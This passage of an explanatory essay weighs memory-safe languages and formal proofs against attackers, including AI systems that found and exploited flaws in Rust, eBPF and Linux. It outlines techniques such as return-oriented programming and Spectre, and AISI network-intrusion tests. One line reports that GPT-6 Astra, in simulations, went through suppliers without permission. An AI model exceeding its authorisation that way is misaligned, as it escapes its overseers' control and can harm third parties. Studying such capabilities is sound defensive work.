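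That distribution matches seL4's record, but the number of bugs is high for research systems with few users. Verified code still has to receive messages and store data, and the developers had not verified the code for those tasks. They had also made false assumptions about the operating system and network.

### What a proof can and can't assure

Murray and van Oorschot argue that a proof alone can't establish that a real system is secure. A proof is a deduction about a mathematical model, but the claim that a machine is secure is about the physical world, and people can support it only with observations. For the same reason, an attack on the machine shows that the model left something out, but doesn't refute the proof.

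They illustrate this with a few lines of C that read an array element only after testing that the position is in range. Before 2018, a researcher could have used a reasonable model of a processor to prove that the code affects only the parts of the cache that hold its own variables. The Spectre attack then showed that many processors start the read before the test has finished, so an out-of-range position can affect other parts of the cache. The proof's conclusion would have been false for those processors even though the deduction was sound.

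Murray and van Oorschot argue that much of a proof's value comes from focusing doubt on its assumptions. An auditor of seL4 can set aside thousands of lines of C and study the assembly code, the boot code and the hardware. Non-experts rarely examine the assumptions. Murray and van Oorschot found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free". Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand the main theorem well enough to teach it.

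They also ask whether the changes developers make for the sake of a proof are the ones that stop attacks. A developer may simplify code or forbid a feature because the proof requires it, and users then have to live with the change whether or not any attacker would have exploited that feature. For example, the ban on interrupts makes sense where secrets must not leak between groups of programs, but some users want only their memory kept separate. The theorem as stated doesn't apply to their systems unless they disable interrupts too.

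Murray and van Oorschot leave open how useful a proof remains when one of its assumptions turns out to be false. Strictly, the theorem no longer applies to the machine, but in practice the damage depends on which assumption fails. The false assumption about caches let a program with unusual authority crash the kernel, but there is no sign that it let anyone take control. A network card that could write anywhere in memory would be far worse, because an attacker who controlled its driver could replace the proved code.

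## What have AI systems found when they attacked these defenses?

In 2026, AI systems found many holes in the software that enforces several of these defenses. Anthropic's models found several dozen errors in how the Rust compiler checks programs, and more than 100 in the part of Linux that decides which small programs may run inside the kernel. A Microsoft system found memory errors in Rust's standard library. Most of these holes are useful only to an attacker who can write code that the victim compiles or loads, and do little for someone who can only send a program hostile data. That year, an OpenAI system also wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, which is mostly written in C.

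### Flaws that don't crash anything

Early AI bug hunts concentrated on memory errors in C and C++, partly because such errors are easy to confirm. Carlini and colleagues give this as one reason their work on Mythos Preview focused on them. A tool called AddressSanitizer halts a program when it makes a bad memory access, so researchers can quickly tell real flaws from false reports. The team sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that an earlier model had found, and all 112 were real.

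A mistake in a compiler's rules usually crashes nothing. The compiler simply accepts a program that it should reject. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls this kind of mistake a logic bug, meaning that the software breaks a rule, often an unwritten one, about how it should behave. The team compared four ways for a language model to find such bugs:

- In agentic code review, the model reads the source code, guesses where a rule might fail and tests the guess.
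- In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to argue that the code always obeys the rule, and suspects a bug wherever the argument fails. No proof checker verifies the argument, as Isabelle did for seL4.
- In assisted fuzzing, the model writes checks for the rule, and a fuzzer generates the inputs.
- In symbolic execution, a separate program runs the code on unknowns instead of actual values and solves for values that would break the rule.

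*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test on 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed: nine in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in two compression libraries. The model received the unfixed code and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. It scored if any input gave different results in the fixed and unfixed versions. For each bug, each method had three runs with the rule the bug broke supplied and three without it.

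| Method, using Claude Mythos 5 | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The simplest methods did best. The proof method may have gained so much from knowing the rule because a proof needs a statement to prove. With only 21 bugs, though, the gap between 11 and 8 could be chance. The count of 13 bugs for symbolic execution is misleading, because the model found them while reading the code and the symbolic engine confirmed only two.

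Eight of the 21 bugs were in image-png, which is written in Rust. A memory-safe language can't stop a decoder from producing the wrong picture if the decoder stays within its own memory.

Newer models are much better at this work. In code review without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs and Opus 4.5 found five. Antipov (2026) reports in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Part of that gain may come from memory, since the newer models already knew about some of the old bugs. But memory can't explain all of it, because the searches also found 316 bugs outside the benchmark, 127 of which were new to the developers.

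### Two holes in the Rust compiler

The team then applied the proof method to Rust itself. They asked Claude to prove that safe Rust code is always type-safe, meaning that a program never treats a value of one type as another. Where the proof failed, Claude looked for a program that broke type safety. It found several dozen type-safety issues. The Rust developers have fixed some and are still working through others.

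*Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program with no unsafe code that the compiler wrongly accepts. The program borrows an element of a nested array, but destroys the inner array while still working out which element to borrow. The compiler fails to detect that these steps conflict, so the program reads freed memory, the error that Rust's borrowing rules exist to prevent.

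Developers traced the flaw to a test version of the compiler from April 2019, which introduced a new way of working out how long a borrow lasts. The flaw went unnoticed for more than seven years, until it was reported on August 4, 2026. It was still open on December 3, along with about 178 similar issues. Rust's developers knew about many soundness holes before any AI went looking, so finding more adds to a known problem.

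People still had to check Claude's work. Carlini, who helped run the study, isn't a Rust expert, so he gave the program to expert Rust developers before filing the report. Other candidates are waiting for the same check because the team doesn't want to flood the project with poor reports.

On October 13 a user named jsnell reported an even older hole. It isn't clear whether AI helped to find it. Owen (2026), in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means*, explains that a Rust type can require its contents to last the whole time the program runs. The cleanup code that runs when a value is destroyed may rely on this. But the compiler didn't always enforce the requirement when a program put something new into an existing value. The cleanup code could then save a reference to something short-lived, and the program could use the reference after freeing the memory.

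The Rust project gave the flaw high priority but not the highest. In its note on the report, the project wrote that a bug nobody found in 11 years "cannot actually be that easy to hit". Those 11 years are good evidence that programmers rarely hit the flaw by accident, but much weaker evidence that it is hard to find deliberately, since Claude found dozens of type-safety issues when asked to look.

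### Who can use a compiler hole

If a photo-sharing site decodes its users' pictures with a Rust program, an attacker can send any picture, but the site's developers wrote and compiled the code before that picture arrived. The compiler flaw matters only if the developers happened to write the unusual pattern that the compiler mishandles. For the 11-year-old flaw, that would take what the Rust project calls "an intentionally malicious Drop implementation" (Drop is Rust's name for cleanup code). Ordinary cleanup code closes files and releases memory without letting references escape.

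An attacker who can get source code into the site's program is in a much stronger position, but usually doesn't need a compiler hole, because safe Rust can read and delete files, run other programs and send data over the network. An attack in August 2026 could have been written entirely in memory-safe code. *Атака на пакет arrayref Rust* (2026), a notice on a Russian Linux site, reports that someone published a new version of arrayref, a widely used Rust library, that depended on a malicious package. The package's build script, a program that runs while a developer compiles the code, downloaded malware. The Rust security team thinks the attacker had taken over the library author's computer or account.

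Compiler holes matter when somebody uses the compiler as a security boundary. A company might compile and run strangers' Rust code alongside its own, with only the language's rules to keep the two apart. A reviewer might approve a contribution quickly because it has no unsafe blocks. In both cases, a hole lets a hostile author do what the absence of unsafe code was supposed to prevent. Anthropic describes its Rust findings as bugs, not vulnerabilities in the traditional sense, but warns that its example could introduce type-confusion flaws into code that looks type-safe.

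Kern's safe coding, too, is meant only to prevent accidents. The compiler holes barely weaken Rust's guarantee against accidents. They matter more to a user who expected Rust to contain a hostile programmer, though Rust alone never offered that protection.

### A checker for hostile programs

eBPF is a Linux system that lets users load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic or measure performance. These programs run with the kernel's privileges, so one bad memory access could expose the whole machine. Before a program runs, a part of the kernel called the verifier examines its possible paths and rejects it unless it can prove that every memory access is valid.

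The verifier tracks what each of the program's variables might contain at each step. Suppose a program looks up a customer in a table and gets back a pointer to the record, or a null pointer if there is no such customer. If the program tries to read the record immediately, the verifier rejects the program because the pointer might be null. If the program first checks whether the pointer is null, the verifier records that the pointer can't be null on one branch and allows the read there.

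When its rules are correct, the verifier prevents the whole class of bad memory accesses by construction, much as Rust's rules do. But people write programs specifically to fool the verifier, and any mistake in its tracking could let a harmful program through.

Using the proof method, Claude found more than 100 such mistakes. According to Antipov, one of them, CVE-2026-98041, had been in the kernel since 2020 and could let an ordinary user take control of the machine. The verifier has a rule about pointers that can't be null, and it applied the rule even to comparisons of only the lower 32 bits. A non-null 64-bit pointer can have zeros in all of those bits, so the verifier could approve a dangerous read. The kernel's developers have received all the reports and been releasing fixes for several months.

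Most of the other mistakes may be less useful to attackers, since a program that the verifier wrongly accepts doesn't necessarily do anything harmful. Many Linux distributions also let only privileged users load eBPF programs by default. Claude found rules in both Rust and the verifier that accept programs they should reject. In Rust these errors are mostly an embarrassment, because the user usually wrote or chose the program. But an attacker can write the program that the verifier checks, so the same kind of error there can give the attacker control of the machine.

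### Misplaced trust in Rust's standard library

Nearly every Rust program uses the standard library, and much of that library contains unsafe code, which the compiler can't check. Microsoft's FORGE Lab searched the library for bugs with Hyenas, a research version of the company's AI vulnerability scanner. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports several memory-safety flaws, including some that a program can trigger without containing unsafe code itself. Bae sorts the flaws by what the unsafe code wrongly relied on.

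Some of the code relied on other code not panicking. A panic is Rust's controlled stop after an error, during which the program runs its cleanup code. A hypothetical example is a function that removes unwanted items from a list by calling a test that the programmer supplies. While the function moves items around, the list may briefly contain the same item twice. The function corrects this before it finishes, but if the test panics halfway, the cleanup code frees that item twice.

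Other code relied on the programmer's own types to behave correctly. For instance, a function might reserve just enough memory for the number of items a sequence reported, then copy the items without counting them. If the reported number was too low, the copy would overflow that memory. The wrong number would be the programmer's mistake, but safe code isn't supposed to be able to corrupt memory even when it contains mistakes.

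The remaining flaws came from trusting the underlying system. For example, a program might ask the operating system to fill a 64-byte buffer, and the system might report that it wrote 100 bytes. If the library accepts that number without checking it, it may treat the 36 bytes of memory after the buffer as part of the data.

An attacker generally needs some influence over the program's code to exploit misplaced trust in a test or a sequence. But if the program's own code panics or miscounts when it receives unusual data, an outsider might be able to trigger the error. Misplaced trust in the system mostly helps someone who already controls the operating system, and that person rarely needs a flaw in Rust. This kind of trust would matter more in programs designed to keep secrets from the machine they run on.

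Bae says the first two patterns are familiar ones that remain difficult, while flaws at the boundary with the system are now within reach. Bae (2026) presents the same findings on Microsoft's security blog, in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, and concludes that Rust's standard is hard to meet but worth keeping. That seems right, because a flaw in the standard library is in one reviewed place, and fixing it there repairs every program that its developers rebuild with the new version. C programmers would have to find the same mistake in each program separately.

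### A flaw that cloud customers could reach

Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview includes a case of memory corruption in software written in a memory-safe language. The target was a virtual machine monitor, a program that cloud companies use to run many customers' systems on one computer while keeping them apart. Carlini and colleagues did not name the monitor because nobody had patched the flaw.

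The flaw was in one of the monitor's unsafe operations, and it let a malicious customer write outside the bounds of an object in the monitor's memory. The team thought an attacker could easily use it to crash the monitor, and could conceivably use it as part of a larger attack. Mythos Preview tried to build a working exploit but failed.

Amazon Web Services' *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), published the same day, closely matches this description. It describes an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker, Amazon's open-source virtual machine monitor, which is written in Rust. A user with full control inside a virtual machine could crash the monitor or potentially run code on the host computer. GCVE credits Anthropic with finding the flaw. The two reports may well describe the same flaw, though neither confirms it. GCVE lists corrected versions of Firecracker, while Anthropic called its flaw unpatched.

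This case weakens the argument for memory-safe software more than the compiler holes do. The attacker doesn't need the source code, only full control inside a virtual machine, which cloud customers normally have. But the flaw was in code that the programmers had marked as outside the compiler's protection, so a company looking for it would have known where to start.

### False proofs and unproved code

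A proof checker such as Lean or Rocq is also a gatekeeper, but for proofs instead of programs. The worst flaw in one would let someone prove a false statement, such as 0 = 1. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so they could then "prove" that any program is secure.

As with a compiler, the danger depends on who writes the input. A team verifying its own kernel has no reason to exploit a hole in the checker and would only run into one by accident. A company that accepted programs from strangers because they came with machine-checked proofs would be in the same position as Linux with eBPF. A hostile author could search for a hole and build the proof around it. Rechecking the proof with a second, separately written checker would make this harder, because the attacker would need a hole in both.

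Attackers often have an easier route through code that no proof covers. lean-zip is a compression program with machine-checked proofs in Lean. According to kirancodes.me, a tiny archive file with a false size for its contents could crash it, because the program would ask for more memory than the computer had. The ordinary unzip program checks the size first. The proofs covered compressing and decompressing data, but no theorem covered the module that reads the archive's headers. The flaws that Anthropic reported in seL4 this year were also outside the proved code.

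None of this required a false proof. Anyone who can send lean-zip a file can exploit the flaw, so in practice the missing theorem exposed users to more potential attackers than a bug in Lean would have.

### 948 ways to take over Linux

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a much larger search of the Linux kernel by a system of AI agents that look for flaws, confirm them, test whether an attacker could use them and write patches. In a single run costing $1.2 million, the system confirmed and wrote patches for 948 flaws that allow local privilege escalation, in which someone who can already run an ordinary program on a machine gains full control of it. Such flaws are valuable to attackers as the second step of a break-in, after they have taken over something less privileged, such as a web server.

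*AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents built a working exploit for each of the 948 flaws, at about $1,280 per flaw. *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (Slashdot, 2026), quoting the news site Axios, says the system had identified 1,724 flaws, so it could exploit 55% of them. It also used at least ten attack techniques that nobody had described before.

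About a third of the flaws were already under public discussion, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Those exploits may still have been valuable, because people can discuss a bug publicly without anyone fixing it or noticing that an attacker could use it.

The price is perhaps the most important number. An attacker could hardly hire a specialist for a few days with $1,280, but here it bought a tested way to control one of the world's most widely used kernels. However, an average hides the cost of failed attempts. An attacker who wants a single exploit can stop after the first success, but can't know in advance which attempt will work. Carlini and colleagues make this point about a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. The run that found it cost less than $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost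 almost $20,000.

### Why the counts are hard to compare

The counts of 948 flaws in a C kernel and several dozen in the Rust compiler measure different things, so they don't show that Rust is twenty or thirty times safer.

| Target | Number | What the searchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 948 | Flaws with a working exploit that gives full control |
| eBPF verifier | More than 100 | Cases where the verifier breaks its own rules |
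| Rust compiler | Several dozen | Type-safety issues |
| Rust standard library | Several | Memory-safety flaws, some reachable from safe code |

Producing an exploit is much harder than finding a broken rule. If OpenAI had counted as Anthropic did in the Rust study, its total would have been at least 1,724. Counting at a different stage of review or repair can change a total even more. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives figures for Mythos Preview's search of 281 open-source projects, as of May 22. The model produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 and judged 1,726 of them to be real. Developers had released 97 fixes, and 88 findings had become published advisories. The 90.8% success rate in the reviewed group may not apply to the rest, because the candidates sent for review were probably not chosen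 at random.

Programmers also apply different standards to C and Rust, so Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, warns against comparing the two languages' CVE counts. If a program passes a buffer to a C library function with the wrong length and memory gets corrupted, people blame the program. But a Rust function that safe code can call has to be safe whatever the caller does. If any such call could corrupt memory, people blame the library, even if no real program has ever made that call. Rust's CVE count therefore includes flaws that nobody would report in C.

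The verifier is a small part of the Linux kernel, so some of the flaws OpenAI found could be in it. Per line of code, the verifier would look far worse than the rest of Linux, but only because every small error in its rules counts as a flaw. The kernel's 948 flaws may not all be memory errors. A missing permission check can also give a user full control, and Rust would not have prevented it.

A fair comparison would give the same model the same budget to attack C and Rust versions of one program, then count the working exploits. None of these searches did that. They do show that AI can find holes both in a checker's rules and in ordinary code. The holes it found in Rust have not led to anything close to OpenAI's number of working exploits, but nobody has reported spending $1.2 million trying to produce them.

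### How much AI can do without help

The claims above come mostly from companies that sell AI models, and some are based on a few striking examples. In a November 2026 review, Lbath and colleagues tried to put such claims on a common scale, modeled on the levels used for self-driving cars. They collected more than 50,000 sources and rated how much of each task AI systems could do without a person. They assigned a system a level only if most of its results were valid.

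They conclude that by October 2025, AI agents could find, confirm and patch vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention. That was before companies built the restricted models of 2026. Within months, models that anyone can download reached a similar level at finding and confirming flaws. A company can therefore delay attackers by limiting access to its best model, but probably not for long.

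The review measures accuracy by the share of reported flaws that turn out to be real. It can't measure how many flaws a system missed, because nobody knows the true number in a large program. The same problem affects any claim that a defense has withstood an AI search. If a model finds nothing in formally verified code, the code may be correct or the model may not be good enough yet, so the proof is better evidence of correctness than the failed search.

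Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attacks, despite this year's surge in disclosures. Public records miss attacks that nobody detected, so this finding is only mildly reassuring.

The review also finds that established secure design practices have the best support, while defenses built on language models are the least measured. Even the good evidence is mostly about older attackers, since nearly all of Android's figures come from years when no model could write a reliable exploit. There are few tests against the new attackers. In the CHERI test on FreeBSD, no model tried to adapt the exploits to the new hardware. Calif's attack on Apple's memory tagging is a rare case where a model helped people break a defense that was switched on.

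## Where do attackers go when a class is closed?

An attacker who can't overflow a buffer in one program can try an older program that nobody converted, a mistake in the access rules, a weakness in the hardware, or a stolen password. Closing a class reduces the number of flaws in a product, and the limited evidence suggests that other flaws don't replace them one for one. But an attacker needs only one way in, so fewer flaws don't necessarily mean fewer break-ins. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models took over a hardened company network whose designers had left no deliberate opening.

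### How attackers answered non-executable memory

An attacker could once put machine instructions in the 200-byte name described at the start and overwrite the return address so that the processor jumped to them. Processor and operating-system makers responded by marking each page of memory as writable or executable, but never both. *A survey of Hardware-based Control Flow Integrity (CFI)* (2017) calls this an effective defense against injected code, because the processor will not run anything stored as data.

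The overflow still let attackers choose the return address, so they pointed it at code the program already contained. According to *Code injection attacks on harvard-architecture devices* (2009), the first published technique was to jump into libc, the standard C library. Nearly every C program loads libc, and one of its functions runs any command passed to it.

Whole functions gave attackers little flexibility, as *The never ending war in the stack* (2020) explains, so they began to chain much smaller pieces. Hovav Shacham described this method, return-oriented programming, in 2007. Each piece, or gadget, is a few existing instructions that end in a return. A return takes the next address from the stack and jumps to it, and the attacker has just filled the stack. To write a chosen number to a chosen place, the overflowing bytes might contain:

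1. the address of a gadget that loads the next stack value into register A, followed by the number
2. the address of a gadget that loads the next stack value into register B, followed by the place
3. the address of a gadget that stores A at the place in B

The program then does what the attacker wants without running any injected code. With enough gadgets, an attacker can perform any computation. Defenses that check only returns miss a later variant whose gadgets end in jumps.

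Non-executable memory stopped injected code from running, as intended, but attackers found another use for the same overflows. A bounds check prevents the out-of-bounds write that all these techniques start with, so attackers have to find a different flaw.

### Code that nobody converted

Attackers may find it easiest to look for the same mistake in another program. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in November 2026 of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes him as blaming "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long" rather than new methods of attack. Linux kernel developers alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month.

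Unconverted code can also endanger converted code on the same machine. A photo decoder written in Rust usually runs on a kernel written in C, and an attacker who takes over the kernel can read or change the decoder's memory.

### Flaws in logic and permissions

A shop might show each invoice at a web address ending in the invoice's number. A customer looking at invoice 1041 changes the number to 1042 and sees a stranger's invoice, because the site checks that visitors have logged in but not that the invoice is theirs. This works even though the database query uses a bound parameter, which prevents SQL injection, and the program has no memory errors. Even a proof that the code matches its specification would succeed if the specification also omitted the ownership check.

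This kind of flaw, called missing authorization, is difficult to close by construction because each application has its own rules about who may see what, whereas every array has the same rule about its bounds. A web framework can refuse any request for which the developer has written no rule, so forgetting one locks customers out, but it can't check whether the rules the developer did write are correct.

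### Two ways hardware breaks a software proof

A proof about software assumes that the processor and memory chips behave as their makers promise. Rowhammer breaks the assumption that memory keeps the last value written to it. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of tiny cells. If a program rapidly reads one row many thousands of times, cells in neighboring rows can lose enough charge to flip a bit before the chip's next refresh.

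A Rowhammer attack reads the same rows of memory repeatedly until bits flip in neighboring rows. The attacking program reads only memory it is allowed to read, so it passes every bounds check. Researchers described the effect in 2014. A year later, a team at Google used it to flip bits in the tables that record which memory a program may use, and took control of a Linux kernel.

Chip makers added circuits that detect heavily read rows and refresh their neighbors early. Many of these circuits track only some of the rows, and researchers have repeatedly found reading patterns that they miss. In September 2025 a team from ETH Zurich and Google flipped bits in all 15 DDR5 memory modules it tested from one large manufacturer. Since 2024 the DDR5 standard has included an option to count how often each row is read. Exact counting would come close to closing the class if the chip refreshed the neighbors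 before the count reached the level at which bits start to flip, because no reading pattern could avoid being counted. A software update can't add these counters to memory modules already in use.

Spectre breaks the assumption that code the program skips has no effect. Consider this line of C, which reads a table entry only if position *i* is in range:

```
if (i < length) y = table[data[i] * 64];
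```

The processor saves time by predicting the outcome of the test from earlier outcomes. An attacker supplies many valid positions, so that the processor comes to predict "in range", and then supplies one far outside the array. The processor reads a secret byte from that location and uses it to choose which table entry to fetch. When the test fails, the processor discards the results, but the fetched entry stays in the cache. The attacker then times reads of the table and works out the byte from which entry loads fastest. Rust's array checks are tests of the same kind, so memory-safe code can leak secrets this way too.

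Compilers can make the processor wait for the test's result, or force the position into range even when the guess is wrong. Operating systems can clear the record of past guesses when they switch between programs, and browsers can keep different websites in separate processes. These measures slow programs down, and each covers only some variants. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich showed that on many AMD processors and some older Intel ones, a cloud customer's virtual machine could read secrets from the program running it. Linux's developers added another clearing step in response.

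Rowhammer and Spectre usually require the attacker to already be running code on the victim's computer, and both are hard to carry out reliably. But well-funded attackers do combine hardware weaknesses with software flaws. Operation Triangulation, an iPhone attack analyzed by the security company Kaspersky, began with a flaw in font-handling code and later used undocumented hardware registers to bypass a memory protection. Shaw (2026), in *A new analysis of CVE vulnerabilites*, says that CHERI would have stopped the attack at its first exploit. Shaw works for Codasip, which develops CHERI processors, so this is a supplier's judgment. Still, blocking one exploit in a chain does stop the attack if the attacker can't replace it.

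### Passwords, suppliers and people

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes how the agency's testers broke into a critical infrastructure organization. They first sent phishing emails, and some employees ran the attached files, but this gave the testers no access. The testers then found a web shell, a page that lets whoever opens it run commands on the server, left over from an earlier vulnerability disclosure program. From that server they found login credentials on a badly configured shared drive and moved into the internal network. The web shell and the exposed credentials would have been just as useful if all the organization's software had been memory-safe.

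AI models have taken similar routes. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real companies' systems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of the models got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials. Attackers can also go through a supplier, as they did with the Rust library arrayref. AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra went through suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

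Some of these routes can also be closed by construction. For example, a passkey replaces a password with a secret key that stays on the user's devices or in their password manager. It answers each login request with a signature tied to the website's address, so a fake site can't collect anything the real site would accept. But an attacker could still steal the login session afterwards, or persuade an employee to approve a fraudulent payment.

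### Were attacks displaced or reduced?

If attackers simply moved from closed classes to open ones, other flaws should increase as memory errors disappear. In Android, memory errors fell by far more than other flaws rose, so the total went down. This is evidence of a real reduction in flaws, but it doesn't show whether attackers gave up or moved to other targets.

MITRE's yearly list of dangerous weaknesses seems to show a shift from memory errors toward permission errors, but at least part of the apparent decline in memory errors comes from a change in how MITRE grouped the records. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, missing authorization rose from ninth place to fourth, while out-of-bounds writes fell from second to fifth. The 2025 edition also listed separately three specific kinds of buffer overflow that MITRE had previously merged into broader entries. They ranked 11th, 14th and 16th.

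CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities better reflects what attackers do. Of the four classes compared earlier, operating-system command injection had the most known exploited cases. It resembles SQL injection, except that the attacker's text becomes part of a command to the operating system. Developers can usually prevent it by passing the text as a separate argument. This suggests that attackers still succeed with old mistakes that have known remedies, which fits Horne's diagnosis. But there were only 20 cases, too few to establish a trend.

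Attackers use only a tiny share of the available flaws. CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, according to *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026). Shaw counted more than 314,000 published CVE records in March 2026, so fewer than one in 200 were in the catalog. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos point out that if three or four software products run on 90% of computers, one exploit for each is enough to threaten that 90%. A company could therefore remove most of its flaws and still leave more than attackers need.

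As a toy example, suppose a company has 100 flaws that would each let an attacker in, and exploiting each one costs a random amount between zero and $100,000. The cheapest of *n* such flaws costs, on average, $100,000/(*n* + 1), or about $990 when *n* is 100. If the company closes a class that accounts for 70 of the flaws, the cheapest of the remaining 30 costs about $3,200, an increase of only about $2,200. With one flaw left, the average is $50,000, so most of the protection comes from removing the last few.

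Real costs are harder to measure. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos cite a 2017 study by the research organization RAND, which found that developing a working exploit took a median of 22 days. OpenAI's Linux search this year averaged $1,280 per exploit, far less than a specialist's pay for 22 days. The two studies covered different flaws, but a drop this large could outweigh the extra cost that a partly closed class imposes on attackers. Martin reported in November that experts had seen no rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws, so the predicted wave of attacks had not yet appeared.

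### A hardened network with no planted way in

AISI's earlier test networks contained a weak path for models to find. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of them, which required a 32-step attack on a small, poorly defended company. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

The new network, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate domains for corporate, management and research systems, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The network had "no intentionally planted route to compromise", according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*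 (2026).

Each model started on a computer with access to the network but no login credentials for its domains. It had to recover the scrambled password of the research domain's main administrator, which would give it control of the Windows systems there. AISI gave the models only this goal.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
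| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier networks. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy to last much longer.

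The test was easier than a real attack. A mistake in the router's setup let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer ones. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. In 15 hours, a competent security team might have noticed the attacker and cut them off. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that helps protect stored credentials.

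Zero Energy gives little evidence about how the models would do against a closed class, because Windows is written largely in C and C++ and the network's security depended on good configuration and expert review. The designers knew of no way in, which is much weaker than a guarantee that none exists. The router mistake is a realistic example of what attackers could still use after a class is closed, since nobody planted it and no programming language or kernel proof would have prevented it.

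Other targets have held up better. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, with challenges in four grades of difficulty. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any in the top grade, "Elite".

### What would be left after memory safety

In *Escaping the Quicksand* (August 2026), computer scientists Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, one of whom helped design CHERI, argue that memory safety would be a big step forward but would solve only part of the problem. They expect "higher- and lower-level problems" to become prominent soon afterwards. They also think the world has too much existing software and hardware to replace all of it.

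They trace the trouble to how engineers have built systems for 75 years, working from prose descriptions and then testing and fixing the result. Prose is ambiguous and can't be used to check a program automatically. Tests cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, since a program that takes a megabyte of input has more than 10^1,000,000 of them. Even experts end up with incompatible ideas of what a system should do. For example, one part of the compiler gcc treats pointers as plain numbers, while another assumes that the object a pointer came from matters.

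Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod expect AI to speed up this race between attackers and defenders but not end it. Cheaper programming will produce more code and therefore more flaws, and automated bug-finding helps attackers at least as much as defenders.

Their remedy starts with specifications that a computer can check against a program's behavior. For the shop that leaked invoices, the specification might be a one-line function that returns true only if the invoice belongs to the customer who asked for it. A testing tool could then send thousands of random requests and apply the function to every response, without anyone listing the expected results, and would soon find the missing check. Developers can do this today in the language they already use. If they need more assurance, they can later try to prove that the program meets the same specification for all inputs. Writing precise specifications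 for shared foundations such as C and processor designs would take a joint effort costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

The proposal addresses logic flaws, which the defenses examined so far mostly do not. But someone still has to think of the rule about ownership, and random tests can miss a case that a determined attacker would look for. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod give no measurements to support their prediction about what would follow memory safety. On Android, logic flaws and other remaining kinds now make up most vulnerabilities, but the total has fallen, so Android's record supports the prediction only in part.

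### Does an infinite supply of flaws mean one in every program?

Some security researchers have long suspected that vulnerabilities are so numerous that fixing one more makes no difference. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos tried to settle the question with a proof. They wrote the Vulnerability Factory, a 622-line C program that contains 11 classic flaws. Each time it runs, it writes and compiles a new module with five more: a stack buffer overflow, a format-string flaw (the program treats a user's text as formatting instructions), an integer overflow, a use-after-free and a command injection.

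After *k* runs there are 11 + 5*k* flaws. This exceeds any limit *C* once *k* is greater than (*C* − 11)/5, so the number of flaws has no upper bound. Each module is a separate component with different buffer sizes, and a developer could fix one without changing the others. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos argue that every flaw would therefore get its own identifier under the CVE rules. They conclude that the set of all software vulnerabilities is infinite.

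That conclusion doesn't imply that every program has a vulnerability. If someone wrote an endless series of programs and every second one had one vulnerability, the total would be infinite, but half the programs would have none. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos agree that it may be possible to find and patch every vulnerability in a particular well-engineered program.

Spring and Illari used results about the limits of computation to argue that undiscovered flaws are practically unlimited. They relied partly on Rice's theorem, under which no single procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behavior has a given nontrivial property. People can still prove such a property for a particular program, as the seL4 team did.

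The Vulnerability Factory is a good argument for closing classes. Patching its modules one at a time would never end, because each run adds five more flaws. But all the generated flaws are copied from five faulty templates in the code that writes the modules. If a developer corrected those templates, every later module would be free of these flaws.

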